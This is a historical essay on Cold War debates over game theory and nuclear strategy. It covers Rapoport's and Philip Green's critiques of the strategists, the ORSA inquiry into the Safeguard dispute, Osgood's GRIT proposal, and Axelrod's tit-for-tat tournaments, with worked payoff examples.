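The Prisoner's Dilemma was Rapoport's favourite example because it used game theory to challenge the people who relied on it. He concluded that "rational" had two incompatible meanings, since it is individually rational to arm and collectively rational not to. In a 1965 passage that Simpson quotes, Rapoport and his colleague Albert Chammah wrote that the paradox "forces a re-examination of our concept of rational decision".

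Most game theorists deny that there is a paradox. In the arming game from the first section, arming is A's dominant strategy, and A's government controls only A's choice. It may wish that both states would hold back, but it can't bring that about alone. On this view there is only one kind of rational choice, and it sometimes has a very bad result.

A defender of Rapoport could answer that two similar governments that reason alike will probably reach the same decision. Let m be the probability that B does whatever A does. A's expected payoff is 3m + (1 − m) if it holds back and 2m + 4(1 − m) if it arms, so holding back is better when m is above three quarters. But this argument uses A's decision as evidence about B's, even though A's decision has no effect on B's. If B has already decided in secret, A still gains a point by arming, whatever B chose.

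So the game theorists have the stronger argument about what a single government should do in a single round. But Rapoport makes a good point about advisers who each serve only one of the two states. Competent advisers on both sides will correctly tell their clients to arm, and both states will end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Better strategic advice can't help them. They need to change the game, for example through inspections, and a government that only asks how to do best against its rival may never look for a way to do that.

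### The Michigan experiments

Rapoport and Chammah studied what people really do in this situation. They ran their experiments at Michigan between 1962 and 1964 and published them the following year in *Prisoner's Dilemma*. The New York Review of Books describes the design. Two students who couldn't communicate played the same game for money 300 times. If both cooperated, both won money from the experimenters. If both defected, both lost some of their own. If only one defected, that player won what the other lost. The experimenters varied the sums to make defection more or less tempting. A table of this kind, in small units of money, looks like this:

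| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 1, 1 | −10, 10 |
| A defects | 10, −10 | −1, −1 |

Over 300 rounds, two players who always cooperate will each win 300 units, and two who always defect will each lose 300. The students tended to cooperate less in the early rounds, as they learned what they could gain or lose by defecting, and more later on. By the end, more than half of the male pairs had locked into cooperation. Women cooperated less, for reasons that remained unclear.

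Sometimes one player kept cooperating while the other kept defecting. These "martyr" runs converted the defector about two times in seven. With the payoffs in the table, a martyr gets 9 units less per round than by defecting, and gains an extra 2 units in every later round if the partner converts. A five-round martyr run therefore makes up its losses, on average, only if at least 79 or so rounds remain and the new cooperation lasts.

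A government might accept odds like these on a weapons programme, because it sets arms budgets every year, but it can't accept them on a surprise attack, which may leave it no later rounds in which to recover its losses. The experiments are therefore relevant to arms races but hardly at all to the decision to strike first. Even the comparison with arms races is loose. The students saw each other's moves immediately and clearly, and they risked only their own pocket money. A government learns about its rival's missiles late and incompletely, and it has to answer to allies and a legislature.

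The results are still better evidence than the game Flood and Dresher arranged in 1950, which had only one pair of players. They show that many ordinary people can come to cooperate without talking, in a long game where backward induction implies defecting in every round. They don't refute the proof that defection is dominant in a single round, and Rapoport would not have wanted anyone to think they did. In *Game Theory Defined* (1992) he insisted that a theory of rational decisions is pure deduction and can't predict how people will behave.

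### Strategy and conscience

Burns (1965), in *Must Strategy and Conscience Be Disjoined?*, summarises the three parts of Rapoport's most combative book. The first criticises theories of rational decision, the second exposes the hazards of strategic thinking, and the third pleads for understanding between the superpowers and for "ideological disarmament". Rapoport's moral argument is that a strategist takes the goals as given and asks only how to reach them. He compared this to chess in a sentence that Kopelman quotes: "One cannot play chess if one becomes aware of the pieces as living souls". He was willing to believe that strategists were decent people in private, but he thought their profession required them to set that decency aside.

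Game theorists usually respond that conscience can be included in the payoffs. Suppose A adds to its own payoff some fraction w of B's. In the arming game, if B holds back, A now gets 3 + 3w by also holding back and 4 + w by arming. If B arms, A gets 1 + 4w by holding back and 2 + 2w by arming. Holding back is better for A in both cases once w is greater than one half, so the theory can represent enough concern for the rival as making restraint the dominant strategy.

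The New York Review of Books raises the problem of people who regret the harm they do and do it anyway. The same calculation applies to them, since a government with a w of 0.3 regrets its rival's losses but still arms.

But somebody has to put w into the model, and Rapoport complained that nobody did. Under the assured-destruction standard, for example, McNamara's staff calculated how many Soviet citizens a given number of warheads would kill. They treated those deaths as a requirement to meet and didn't count them anywhere as a harm. An analyst could have done this work correctly without having to ask whether it was right to threaten a quarter of a country's people.

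Calculation could also serve a moral purpose. McNamara told the NATO allies in Athens how many American lives might be saved if both sides spared cities, using an analyst's estimate to argue for a less deadly war plan. An official who refuses to do such calculations because he finds them repellent doesn't save anyone by refusing. Rapoport would have replied that the estimate made a war with 25 million American dead look like a policy option, and it is hard to say he would have been wrong.

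His alternative owed little to mathematics. A sympathetic reviewer in *The New York Review of Books* found that the game theory in *Strategy and Conscience* contributed nothing to its practical discussion of American and Soviet aims, which drew on Rapoport's personal knowledge of both cultures. That criticism is fair, and it means his technical authority can lend only limited support to his politics. A reader may accept all of his game theory and still think he was too hopeful about the Soviet government.

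### The prestige of a formal theory

O'Neill singles out Rapoport's subtler claim that the mere existence of a formal theory of conflict encouraged people to expect that reasoning from axioms could settle nuclear dilemmas. If Rapoport was right, the theory could have done harm without any strategist ever solving a game.

Rapoport thought that influence also ran from strategy to game theory. In a passage from *Strategy and Conscience* quoted in The New York Review of Books, he attributed much of the interest in game theory to a climate in which strategists were trying to make war respectable again as a normal event among civilised nations. In such a climate, he wrote, game theory could "be sold as a useful science". He thought the grand promises usually came from the military profession and its fringes, and he didn't blame game theorists for the selling.

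Some evidence suggests that outsiders expected a great deal of game theory. O'Neill quotes the journalist John McDonald, who in 1949 found it "more subtle than a Jesuit". At the other end of the period, the Soviet philosopher Petrovskaia assumed that the American strategists' ideas rested on speculation about the mathematics of games. She admired Schelling's abstract theory as original and condemned only his use of it. If a hostile Soviet critic believed that the strategy came from the mathematics, some American readers probably did too.

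Rapoport's claim is plausible but unproven. It depends on officials having accepted advice that they would have questioned if it had not seemed to have a theorem behind it, and he named no such case. When Paul Nitze proposed the first Berlin game, he warned that it could not be used to test policies. Economics and engineering also had great prestige in McNamara's Pentagon, and might have encouraged the same faith in pure reasoning even if von Neumann had never written about games.

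### Schelling's and Brennan's replies

Schelling reviewed *Strategy and Conscience* in the *American Economic Review* in 1964, the same year he denied that his strategic ideas came from game theory. His differences with Rapoport's circle went back at least to October 1959, when he attended a conference on the aims of Michigan's new centre for research on conflict. Tomas Rangil reports that Schelling told his hosts afterwards that he might not entirely share their spirit. He wanted them to study military policy seriously, including how it could be used for peace. He also doubted that there could be one science of peace, and thought that a good theory deals with only a few manageable considerations.

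This last opinion directly answers Rapoport's complaint about oversimplification. A model that included everything relevant to nuclear war would be useless, and Schelling's simple model of mutual fear gave him the unexpected and valuable idea that Americans should want Soviet missiles to be safe from attack. His denial that he had relied on game theory matters more. If it is true, defects in the theory can't discredit his strategy, and Rapoport's arguments about multiple equilibria and zero-sum reasoning don't apply to their best-known target.

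Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute attacked the book in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1965, and Rapoport answered in the same issue with *The Sources of Anguish*. Brennan's count of his institute's pages on game theory came from this dispute. The count refutes the popular belief that strategists spent their days solving matrices, but as O'Neill notes, Rapoport had never claimed that they did. Brennan's figure is some evidence against the claim about prestige, since strategists who wanted to borrow the theory's authority would presumably have mentioned it more often.

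Neither reply answers Rapoport's arguments about probability and conscience, which don't depend on game theory. Those arguments apply to anyone who puts a number on the chance of nuclear war or treats mass killing as a requirement, and systems analysts did both. This is awkward for Rapoport as well as his opponents, because his best objections were to a way of thinking that strategists could have learned from several disciplines, and he had directed them at game theory, the one he knew best.

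Rapoport never gave up on game theory itself. In *Two-Person Game Theory* (1966) he called its limits as a guide to rational decisions in conflict "insuperable", but compared its value to that of psychology, which can give people insight into themselves without telling them how to manipulate others. In 1992 he was still defending the Prisoner's Dilemma, against the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. Schelling, by contrast, wrote in the preface to the 1980 edition of *The Strategy of Conflict* that he had once hoped game theory might be redirected towards practical applications, but now thought that hope mistaken.

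## Philip Green and the critique of strategic expertise, 1961–1971

Rapoport valued game theory but thought strategists misused it. Other critics doubted that anyone could be an expert on nuclear war. The first of them were British scientists who had practised operational research, the wartime method of using measurements of real military operations to improve later ones. Doty (1972), in *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?*, explains why the method did not carry over to nuclear strategy. Wartime analysts could map where bombs had fallen and replace guesses with measurements. Later analysts had no such data on nuclear war and had to rely on assumptions. Better computers only let them draw more elaborate conclusions from those assumptions.

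The physicist P. M. S. Blackett argued in 1961 that if game theory had any practical use, investors and card players would have used it. They had not, so he concluded that it was useless for the much harder problems of war. O'Neill quotes the argument without judging it, but it is weak, because serious poker players now study near-equilibrium strategies that computers work out and that nobody could have calculated in 1961. Still, a poker player counts winnings in chips, and a government has no such unit for war, so game theory's success in poker is little evidence that it works for nuclear strategy.

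Blackett was also a party to the dispute, since Wohlstetter had named him in 1958 among the eminent people who thought deterrence was automatic. Solly Zuckerman, a zoologist who had studied the effects of wartime bombing and now advised the British Ministry of Defence, also attacked the new strategy in 1961. O'Neill lists him among the writers who asserted a link between game theory and nuclear strategy without explaining it.

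The American political scientist Philip Green made a more specific case, first in the *Dissent* magazine article "Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence" (1964) and then in the book *Deadly Logic* (1966). He examined the "Academic Strategists", as he called them, one at a time. He charged that they had chosen their policies first and then described the choice in the language of science. He did not claim that they had derived the policies from game theory.

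### Kahn's civil-defence figures

Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) drew on a civil-defence study that RAND issued in July 1958. Kahn wanted to show that with enough preparation the United States could survive a nuclear war, and so could credibly threaten to strike first. The study needed figures for the size of the Soviet attack, the number of dead, the genetic damage and the harm to the economy. Nobody had observed a nuclear war, or civil defence at work in one, so Kahn and his colleagues chose the figures themselves.

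Green found that Kahn's estimates of the dead from a "likely" attack ranged from 2 million to 90 million, and that Kahn rarely repeated a number. Kahn also cited almost no sources, so readers could not tell why he had chosen a given figure. According to *The Science of Strategy*, a chapter on RAND's deterrence theorists, *Deadly Logic* repeats the charge that Kahn's calculations were merely values he had assigned.

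An analyst who varies the size of the attack, the length of warning and the number of shelters should get very different estimates of deaths. But it is a fault not to tell readers which assumption produces which estimate, because they then can't check whether the encouraging figures depend on an unlikely assumption.

Green's best evidence was a passage in which Kahn admitted that the study had not looked at how the effects of an attack would interact. Kahn was confident that the United States could cope with radioactivity, physical destruction or heavy casualties if each occurred by itself. If they all happened together, he wrote, "one cannot help but have some doubts".

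An example shows how much this omission matters. Suppose a country can recover as long as half its economy still works, and that radioactivity, destruction and casualties would each, alone, leave 75 per cent of it working. The country could recover from any one of them. But if all three strike and each removes a quarter of what the others have left, only 42 per cent still works, and the country cannot recover. Even this assumes that the three do not make each other worse, when in a real war the bombs that injured people would also destroy the hospitals.

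Green further objected that Kahn treated the economy as a collection of separate parts, as if losing some would not seriously affect the rest. He also criticised Kahn for analysing only one stage of the arms race, although systems analysis was supposed to take account of how an opponent would respond. Green wrote that by 1964 Kahn's estimates of the explosive power of a Soviet attack were already out of date.

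He also pointed out that Kahn's doubts could just as well support a desperate search for disarmament, which Kahn had not studied. This is a fair complaint about a book that recommends a national strategy, but less fair to the RAND study, which covered only civil defence. Green exaggerated when he wrote that one can prove anything with such data. Fallout shelters would save some lives in almost any attack, and an analyst can show that without knowing how large the attack would be.

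### Whose values does the theory use?

In *The Question of National Defense* (1959), Oskar Morgenstern wrote that game theory had produced rules of behaviour that applied directly to military problems. His "fundamental lesson" was that the United States and Russia each had an interest in the other having an invulnerable retaliatory force. He said this could be proved rigorously. According to O'Neill, Morgenstern's political writings contain mathematical-sounding terms and comparisons with parlour games, but no models.

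Morgenstern was clearly borrowing game theory's authority. Rapoport had suspected strategists of doing this but hadn't named an example. The case doesn't show that any official believed the advice for that reason. Schelling's reasoning about surprise attack supported the same lesson, so Morgenstern was claiming a proof for a conclusion that had a good informal argument.

Green shared Rapoport's objections that nobody had the payoffs and that non-zero-sum games often have too many solutions. He accepted that von Neumann and Morgenstern had shown how to measure values in principle, by asking people about gambles. For example, an interviewer could set the value of peace with West Berlin still free at 1 and the value of nuclear war at 0, then ask an official what risk of war he would accept to avoid losing Berlin. If his limit is 2 per cent, losing Berlin is worth 0.98 to him, while for a second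 official whose limit is 20 per cent, it is worth 0.80.

Suppose that standing firm carries a 5 per cent risk of war and otherwise saves the city. Its expected value is 0.95, so the first official should give up Berlin and the second should stand firm. Both have applied the theory correctly, and it provides no way to decide which of them speaks for the United States. Green argued that anyone who calls deterrence the "rational" policy claims to know what Americans value. If an analyst assumes from the start that the nation holds the values that go with deterrence, it follows easily that the nation should deter, and game theory adds nothing to the argument.

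That criticism works against Morgenstern but not against Schelling, whose model of mutual fear led to a conclusion that few Americans had wanted beforehand.

Green's more original objection was that game theory is static. A model fixes the players, moves and payoffs at the start, but in a real conflict all of these change. What a government expects to gain affects what it wants, and early results alter later ones. Vietnam soon provided an example, since the humiliating defeat that McNaughton most wanted to avoid in 1965 mattered so much largely because the United States had already committed itself.

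Game theorists can reply that their models need not be static. In Aumann and Maschler's repeated games, for example, players can learn from earlier rounds. A modeller can also make payoffs depend on earlier moves, but has to know in advance how the payoffs will change, and Green doubted that anyone knew this.

### Schelling's volunteers and the trucking game

Schelling had noticed the gap between formal game theory and real bargaining and tried to fill it with small experiments. In one, two people separately divided $100 into two piles and won money only if their divisions matched. Most chose an even split. Schelling inferred that enemies might likewise settle, without talking, on an obvious limit in war, such as not using nuclear weapons at all.

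Green thought these experiments "brilliantly" exposed the weaknesses of formal theory, but he denied that they revealed much about the Cold War. The stakes were tiny or imaginary, the players had no history together, and many of the games involved no real conflict. The players also shared a culture, so they may have agreed because they already thought alike rather than because the situation itself made one answer obvious. American and Soviet leaders might not find the same limit obvious.

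Green countered Schelling with the work of Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss, two psychologists at Bell Telephone Laboratories whose experiments included something closer to hostility. They published their best-known experiment in 1960, and again in 1962 with some later versions. Two players each ran an imaginary trucking company, Acme or Bolt. Each trip paid 60 cents minus a cent for every second it took, so a 20-second trip earned 40 cents and a 90-second trip lost 30. The trucks travelled in opposite directions, and the short route had a stretch only one lane wide. If they met there, one had to back up. Each company also had its own longer road, but taking it meant losing at least 10 cents.

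The obvious solution was to take turns on the short route. In some pairs, though, Acme had a gate with which it could block Bolt's truck, and in others both players had gates. The average results over 20 trips, in cents, were:

| | Acme | Bolt | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has a gate | +122 | +81 | +203 |
| Only Acme has a gate | −119 | −287 | −406 |
| Both have gates | −407 | −469 | −875 |

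The gates made both players poorer, even when only one player had a gate. Bolt lost less when only its rival had a gate than when both did. In a later version, Deutsch and Krauss let the players talk over an intercom, but this alone helped very little.

The experiment is good evidence that people may miss an obvious compromise if they can threaten each other. But it doesn't fit Green's explanation of Schelling's results very well. The players were women who worked for the same telephone company in New Jersey, so they were at least as alike as Schelling's volunteers, yet their common culture did not lead them to the compromise. The money was also imaginary, which is one of the faults Green found in Schelling. And closing a gate costs a few cents, while a country that carries out a nuclear threat might lose its cities, so people may be more careful with missiles than the players were with gates.

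Green asked why anyone should believe Schelling's experiments and not Deutsch's. The results are compatible, because Schelling's experiments concern people who want to match each other's choices, while Deutsch's concern people who can hurt each other. A crisis between nuclear powers has both features, and neither set of experiments shows which would matter more.

### Experts and citizens

Green's criticism of individual strategists supported a political argument. He thought any competent intellectual could grasp the main questions about nuclear weapons: whether a small retaliatory force was enough, whether to prepare for a first strike, and whether to disarm. The answers depended partly on what sort of world a person hoped for. By presenting one answer as a scientific finding, the strategists implied that people who opposed nuclear deterrence were biased or ignorant.

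Green drew on the political scientist David Truman, who held that groups take part in democratic politics mainly through their access to decision-makers. Experts have more access than amateurs, as well as more prestige and higher salaries. If becoming a defence expert required supporting deterrence, the government would hear only from supporters of deterrence, and the public would mistake their shared politics for a scientific consensus.

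The strategists' conclusions also depended on a demanding assumption about governments. Deterrence works only if most of the people in charge of every major nuclear power act rationally for the purposes of deterrence most of the time. Green saw little sign of this in Washington, where officials fought over what the national interest was and acted on poor information. One of his examples was the "missile gap", a Soviet lead in missiles that turned out not to exist.

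The missile gap also shows a weakness in Green's argument about citizens. According to *The Science of Strategy*, the government kept the results of its U-2 spy flights from Congress and the public, so voters argued about the gap without the best evidence against it. Green claimed that ordinary intellectuals could follow the debate, and he mentioned classified material only as an exception. But secrecy probably shut out more people than the strategists' vocabulary did.

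Some of the questions also required technical expertise. Whether bombers would survive a surprise attack is one example, and a citizen with strong moral views may still get it wrong. Green's argument is strongest where an analyst moves from such a question to what the country should do, because that step requires values that calculation cannot supply. He thought the strategists took this step without noticing it or without telling their readers.

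### Wohlstetter's and Bull's defences

Albert Wohlstetter had defended strategic analysis nine months before Green's article appeared. In "Scientists, Seers and Strategy", published in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1963, he called for "the method of science" in comparing political and military strategies. He criticised the natural scientists of the Pugwash conferences, an international movement against nuclear war, for speaking as authorities when, to his knowledge, none of the original participants had done empirical studies of the likely military operations of a nuclear war.

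Green replied that running numbers through a computer did not make Kahn's work any more empirical than Bertrand Russell's opinions. He was right about Kahn's picture of the economy after a war, but his argument is much less convincing when applied to Wohlstetter's own study of bomber bases, which other people could check.

Wohlstetter also thought that the critics had untested beliefs of their own. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009) quotes a 1963 passage in which he rejected both the demand to destroy the Russians before they destroyed America and the demand to disarm or face annihilation. Each rested on a sweeping prediction about a future that nobody could see. In 1960, for example, the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow had told American scientists that if enough countries made enough nuclear weapons, some were certain to explode within ten years. By 1970, none had exploded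 by accident or in war.

Hedley Bull's *Strategic Studies and Its Critics* (1968) replied to several complaints about strategists. He thought that as a group they were no more or less sensitive to morality than other educated people in the West. Critics also charged that strategists took armed force for granted and ignored disarmament. Bull answered that states would keep the capacity for organised violence even under a treaty for total disarmament, since such a treaty could only make weapons fewer and more primitive. Critics who recommend disarmament therefore have to make assumptions about how governments would behave afterwards, and they have no more data on that than Kahn had on nuclear war.

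This is a good answer to critics who offered rival forecasts, but only a partial answer to Green, who claimed no science of his own. He wanted scholars to offer their advice as the limited wisdom of thoughtful people and to make their assumptions and values plain. An honest strategist could do that and still recommend deterrence. Green himself conceded that when the political scientist J. David Singer tried to argue for disarmament with the strategists' reasoning, Singer made a better case against disarmament than for it.

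By 1968 Wohlstetter was expressing some of the critics' doubts about formal methods. In *Theory and Opposed-Systems Design* (1968), he recalled that when he gave up mathematical logic he had resolved not to write about the methodology of social science, for fear that he would never learn any social science. He thought it was too easy to publish formal exercises that might conceivably be relevant to some future study of facts. He was less modest in debate. The military historian Michael Howard admired how he exposed muddled thinking about the arms race, but also recalled "a distinct whiff of burning in the air" (quoted in Zarate and Sokolski).

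### The quarrel over missile defence

The strongest test of these claims to expertise came with Safeguard, the missile defence that President Nixon proposed in March 1969. Doty, a Harvard biochemist, recounts that all the past and current presidential science advisers met at the White House in January 1967 and agreed that the country should not build a nationwide defence against a Soviet attack. Later that year McNamara announced a thinner system against China. It met little resistance until the army began to acquire land for missile sites near Boston, Chicago and other cities, and citizens' groups objected. Nixon moved the sites and reassigned most of them to protect Minuteman missiles in their silos.

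Wohlstetter was the leading supporter of Safeguard outside the government. He argued in Senate testimony that a Soviet force of the size expected in the mid-1970s could destroy all but 5 per cent of the Minutemen. George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put the survivors at 25 per cent. They disagreed about several inputs, including whether the Soviets could reprogramme their attack by noticing which missiles had failed and immediately sending others to the same targets.

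The number of Minutemen that would survive a Soviet attack depended heavily on whether the Soviets could replace warheads that failed to arrive. The administration expected about 420 large Soviet SS-9 missiles with three warheads each, or 1,260 warheads against 1,000 Minuteman silos. Suppose each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of arriving and then a 95 per cent chance of destroying its silo. If the Soviets fix all the targets beforehand, they can aim two warheads at each of 260 silos and one at each of the other 740, and about 193 Minutemen, or 19 per cent, survive. If they can replace every failure, about 1,008 warheads arrive, roughly one per silo, and only 5 per cent of the Minutemen survive.

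Nobody knew whether the Soviets could do this, and the Pentagon had considered such a system for Minuteman and rejected it. More importantly, the opponents argued that although Minuteman might become vulnerable one day, Safeguard would not protect it, because Safeguard relied on a few large radars that the Soviets could destroy first. Doty adds that Safeguard would be useful only against a narrow range of Soviet forces, since it was unnecessary against far fewer than 500 SS-9s and would be overwhelmed by far more.

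In November 1969, three months after the Senate narrowly let Safeguard go ahead, Wohlstetter, a member of the Operations Research Society of America (ORSA), asked the society to examine the professional conduct of his opponents, who were not members. The society appointed a committee of six, and in May 1971 its council voted eight to five to publish the committee's report, which filled the September issue of the society's journal. About ten pages set out sensible guidelines for analysts, and a much longer appendix reviewed the 1969 testimony. The appendix severely criticised Rathjens and his MIT colleagues Jerome Wiesner and Steven Weinberg, and largely approved of Wohlstetter's work.

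The report pleased the White House. *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971), a Federation of American Scientists newsletter strongly hostile to the inquiry, reprints a letter in which Donald Rumsfeld, then a counsellor to Nixon, praised the society's president for performing "a magnificent service". Rumsfeld expected experts appearing before Congress to be considerably more careful in future.

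The five dissenters on the council objected that the society had taken on a "quasi-judicial" role without the powers or the rules of a court. *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972), a collection of letters that the journal printed, contains fuller criticism. The physicist Richard Garwin argued that the committee had examined the wrong question. It asked how vulnerable Minuteman was, as Wohlstetter had suggested, and hardly considered the question before the Senate, whether Safeguard would work. Garwin compared Safeguard to a 200-foot rope sold to a climber who has to descend 300 feet.

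The committee also applied different standards of proof. It let Wohlstetter assume that the Soviets could reprogramme their missiles, reasoning that he had not claimed they could already do so. But anyone who doubted that Soviet submarine-launched missiles could pin the Minutemen down in their silos had to consider every reasonable version of the tactic and show that none would succeed, which few analysts could do for any weapon.

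The society had defenders. Its vice-president, Leslie Edie, saw nothing improper in judging outsiders' work, and compared it to statisticians criticising the statistics in Alfred Kinsey's research on sex. Hugh Miser, the journal's editor, pointed out that the MIT scientists had refused to take part and had turned down an offer to print their comments with the report. He said nobody had shown any of the findings to be wrong. He may well have been right about the arithmetic. Rathjens had made some small errors, and senators who rely on a calculation are entitled to know about errors in it.

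But correcting the errors did not settle the dispute. As Doty observes, two people who used the same assumptions would have got the same answer with high-school mathematics, so the difference between 5 and 25 per cent came almost entirely from their assumptions. Philip Morse, a co-founder and the first president of the society, protested that the report seemed to deny that scientists could honestly differ about assumptions. Peters, Nelson and colleagues (1972), in *Reflections on the ORSA Guidelines*, raised a moral objection closer to Green's, that an analyst could follow the guidelines and still behave inhumanely.

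In one respect the debate had gone better than Green feared. Opponents of the government's policy got a hearing, experts testified on both sides, and half the Senate voted against the president. *The ORSA Guidelines Report*, a retrospective from 1982, calls the debate the first in which the technical arguments about such a decision were fully explored in public. The inquiry that followed changed few minds. Of the people Doty knew who understood the technical questions well, all but one of the supporters of missile defence approved of the inquiry's report, and all the opponents criticised it.

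## Osgood's graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, from 1959

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, proposed a way for two frightened superpowers to begin disarming, a problem that Green's criticism of strategists' arguments leaves open. Under his plan, graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction (GRIT), one government announces a series of small conciliatory steps, carries them out, and invites its rival to reciprocate. Osgood published the plan in *Suggestions for winning the real war with communism* (1959) and then in a book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962).

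### An arms race in reverse

Osgood saw the arms race as a spiral in which each side's threats provoked equal threats from the other. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports a talk in which he argued that because the great powers were already geared to respond to each other, the same habit could bring their arsenals down. Mulford Sibley, another advocate of unilateral steps, pointed out that each side had built up the arms race by acting alone, without a treaty.

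The argument depends on governments responding to cuts as readily as they respond to increases. Suppose each side answers a change in the other's arsenal with a change half as large. If A scraps 10 missiles, B scraps 5, then A scraps another 2.5, and so on, until A has scrapped about 13 and B about 7. If each side instead answers a cut with one only a tenth as large, A scraps about 10 in total and B about 1. Osgood's rules are mostly ways to strengthen the response to a cut.

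Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a Seattle magazine, quotes six of the rules from Osgood's book. A government should announce each step publicly beforehand, describe it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invite the rival to reciprocate in some form. The steps should come from different fields and parts of the world, so a cultural exchange might follow a troop withdrawal. The rival should not be able to predict a step before it is announced. The government must be sincere, because allies and enemies would soon notice if it wasn't. It must keep going for a considerable time even if the rival does nothing or trouble breaks out elsewhere. It should take greater risks only as the rival reciprocates.

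For example, the United States might announce that it will remove 50 warheads from its missiles next month, in full view of Soviet satellites, and that it would welcome a Soviet step of any kind. The next month, it removes them. If the Soviet Union does nothing, the United States announces another step of about the same size. If the Soviet Union withdraws a few regiments from Germany, the United States tries a larger step.

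GRIT differs from unilateral disarmament because Osgood wanted the United States to keep its ability to retaliate. He described this ability as "a security base from which to take limited risks", in a passage Heinrich quotes in *Nuclear Weapons, Unilateral Steps, and Gradualism*. If the rival made a warlike move, Osgood recommended a response firm enough to show that the new policy wasn't weakness but not so harsh that it ended the policy. In 1980 he expanded his rules to ten and put much more emphasis on protecting the initiator from betrayal.

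Osgood shared the strategists' belief in secure retaliatory forces but disagreed about what a country should do once it had them. A strategist who worries that the enemy doubts American resolve will want to demonstrate it. Osgood worried instead that the enemy was afraid and that such demonstrations made it more afraid. His advice suits an assurance game, in which both sides would hold back if they trusted each other. In Chicken, however, a conciliatory step may persuade the rival that one is about to swerve.

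### What a small step can teach

Steps that require a government to give something up are harder to fake than a message on the hotline, and a series of them lets each side learn about the other without risking everything at once.

Suppose A thinks there is an even chance that B is peaceful and will hold back if A does. A peaceful B would answer a small step four times in five, while an aggressive B, which might answer to lull A, would do so one time in five. After one answered step, A can put the chance that B is peaceful at 80 per cent, and after two at 94 per cent. In the assurance game with the −10 payoff, A needed to be about 92 per cent sure before it could safely hold back, so two small exchanges would be enough.

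The same numbers show why Osgood wanted governments to persist. If B ignores the first step, A's estimate falls to 20 per cent. But even a peaceful government ignores one step in five, perhaps because its generals object or its leader is ill. If A continues and B answers the next three steps, A's estimate is back to 94 per cent. A would not see those answers if it gave up after the first failure.

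### Tit for tat and Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs for a tournament of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Hofstadter, 1983) describes the rules. Mutual cooperation earned each program 3 points a round, and mutual defection earned each 1. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got 0. Fourteen people entered, and Axelrod added a program that chose at random. Every program played 200 rounds against each of the others and against a copy of itself, and Axelrod ran the tournament five times to reduce the effect of chance.

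Anatol Rapoport won with the shortest program submitted, tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod sent a detailed analysis to everyone who wanted to enter a second tournament, and received 62 entries from six countries. Rapoport entered tit for tat again, and it won again. Fourteen of the top fifteen programs never defected first, compared with only one of the bottom fifteen. Tit for tat cannot outscore its opponent in a match, because it never defects more often than the other player. It won because both players usually scored well in its matches.

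Axelrod's results encouraged people who thought rivals could learn to cooperate without a treaty. But a program's score depends on which programs it plays against. Axelrod calculated that a more forgiving rule, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, and it came 24th because some entrants had written programs to exploit forgiveness. A rival might also exploit GRIT's forgiveness, although GRIT does not forgive everything.

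Tit for tat also handles accidents badly. Rapoport himself thought it sometimes retaliated too harshly. Suppose A and B both play it, and in round 2 A defects by mistake, perhaps because an officer misunderstands an order:

| Round | A | B | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | defects by mistake | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
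| 4 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | announces restraint and cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |

From round 3 onwards, each player punishes the other for the last punishment. They average 2½ points a round instead of 3, and this would continue forever without another mistake. If mistakes keep happening, however rarely, two tit-for-tat players average only 2¼ points a round in the long run, the same as if they chose every move by tossing a coin.

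In round 6, tit for tat would have A defect again. If A makes a GRIT initiative instead, it gets 2 points fewer in that round and 3 more in the next. If B is an aggressor that always defects, A loses 1 point with each initiative, because it gets 0 instead of 1.

A could have ended this cycle by cooperating in round 6 without announcing anything, since B copies A's last move. But a real government has to interpret the move, and may miss it or suspect a trick. Psychologists have found that people tend to see their own actions as cooperative and the other side's response as inadequate, so two governments that both believe they are playing tit for tat may each be sure that the other defected first. A government that announces its move can at least tell its rival what the move is supposed to mean.

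Bunn and Holloway (1998), in *Arms Control without Treaties*, compare GRIT and tit for tat with *conditional reciprocity*, in which a government offers to act only if the rival does something specific in return:

| | GRIT | Tit for tat | Conditional reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the initiator announce its intention? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does it take more steps before the rival responds? | Yes | No | No |
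| Does it ask for a response? | It invites one | Only implicitly | It requires one |
| Does it specify the response? | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Yes |

Schelling suggested in 1960 that arms control might consist of a unilateral act that continues only if the other side matches it. This arrangement is closer to tit for tat than to GRIT.

### GRIT in the laboratory

Several psychologists tested GRIT with the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978) reports an experiment in which 32 individuals and 32 groups played 30 rounds against one of four fixed programs, believing it was another person. The GRIT program made a general statement of its intentions, announced particular choices in advance and retaliated to some extent when exploited. A competitive program made deceptive announcements. A third program played tit for tat without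 communicating, and a fourth cooperated half the time.

The subjects cooperated most with GRIT, whether they played alone or in groups. The group result matters for foreign policy because governments are groups, and earlier research had found groups less conciliatory than individuals. In the last ten rounds all four programs cooperated every time without announcing it, and by the end the difference in how much subjects cooperated with them had disappeared.

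GRIT beat tit for tat in this experiment, but only the GRIT program could send messages. The result might therefore show only that honest announcements help. A fairer test would have let the tit-for-tat program send a message too, such as a promise to copy the other player's last move.

In a similar experiment, subjects chose before, after or at the same time as the simulated player. Those who chose second could see that the other player had cooperated and exploit that without risk. GRIT still produced more cooperation than the control program, and the difference lasted after the simulated player stopped retaliating. This result counters the simplest version of the fear that people will always exploit a cooperative first move.

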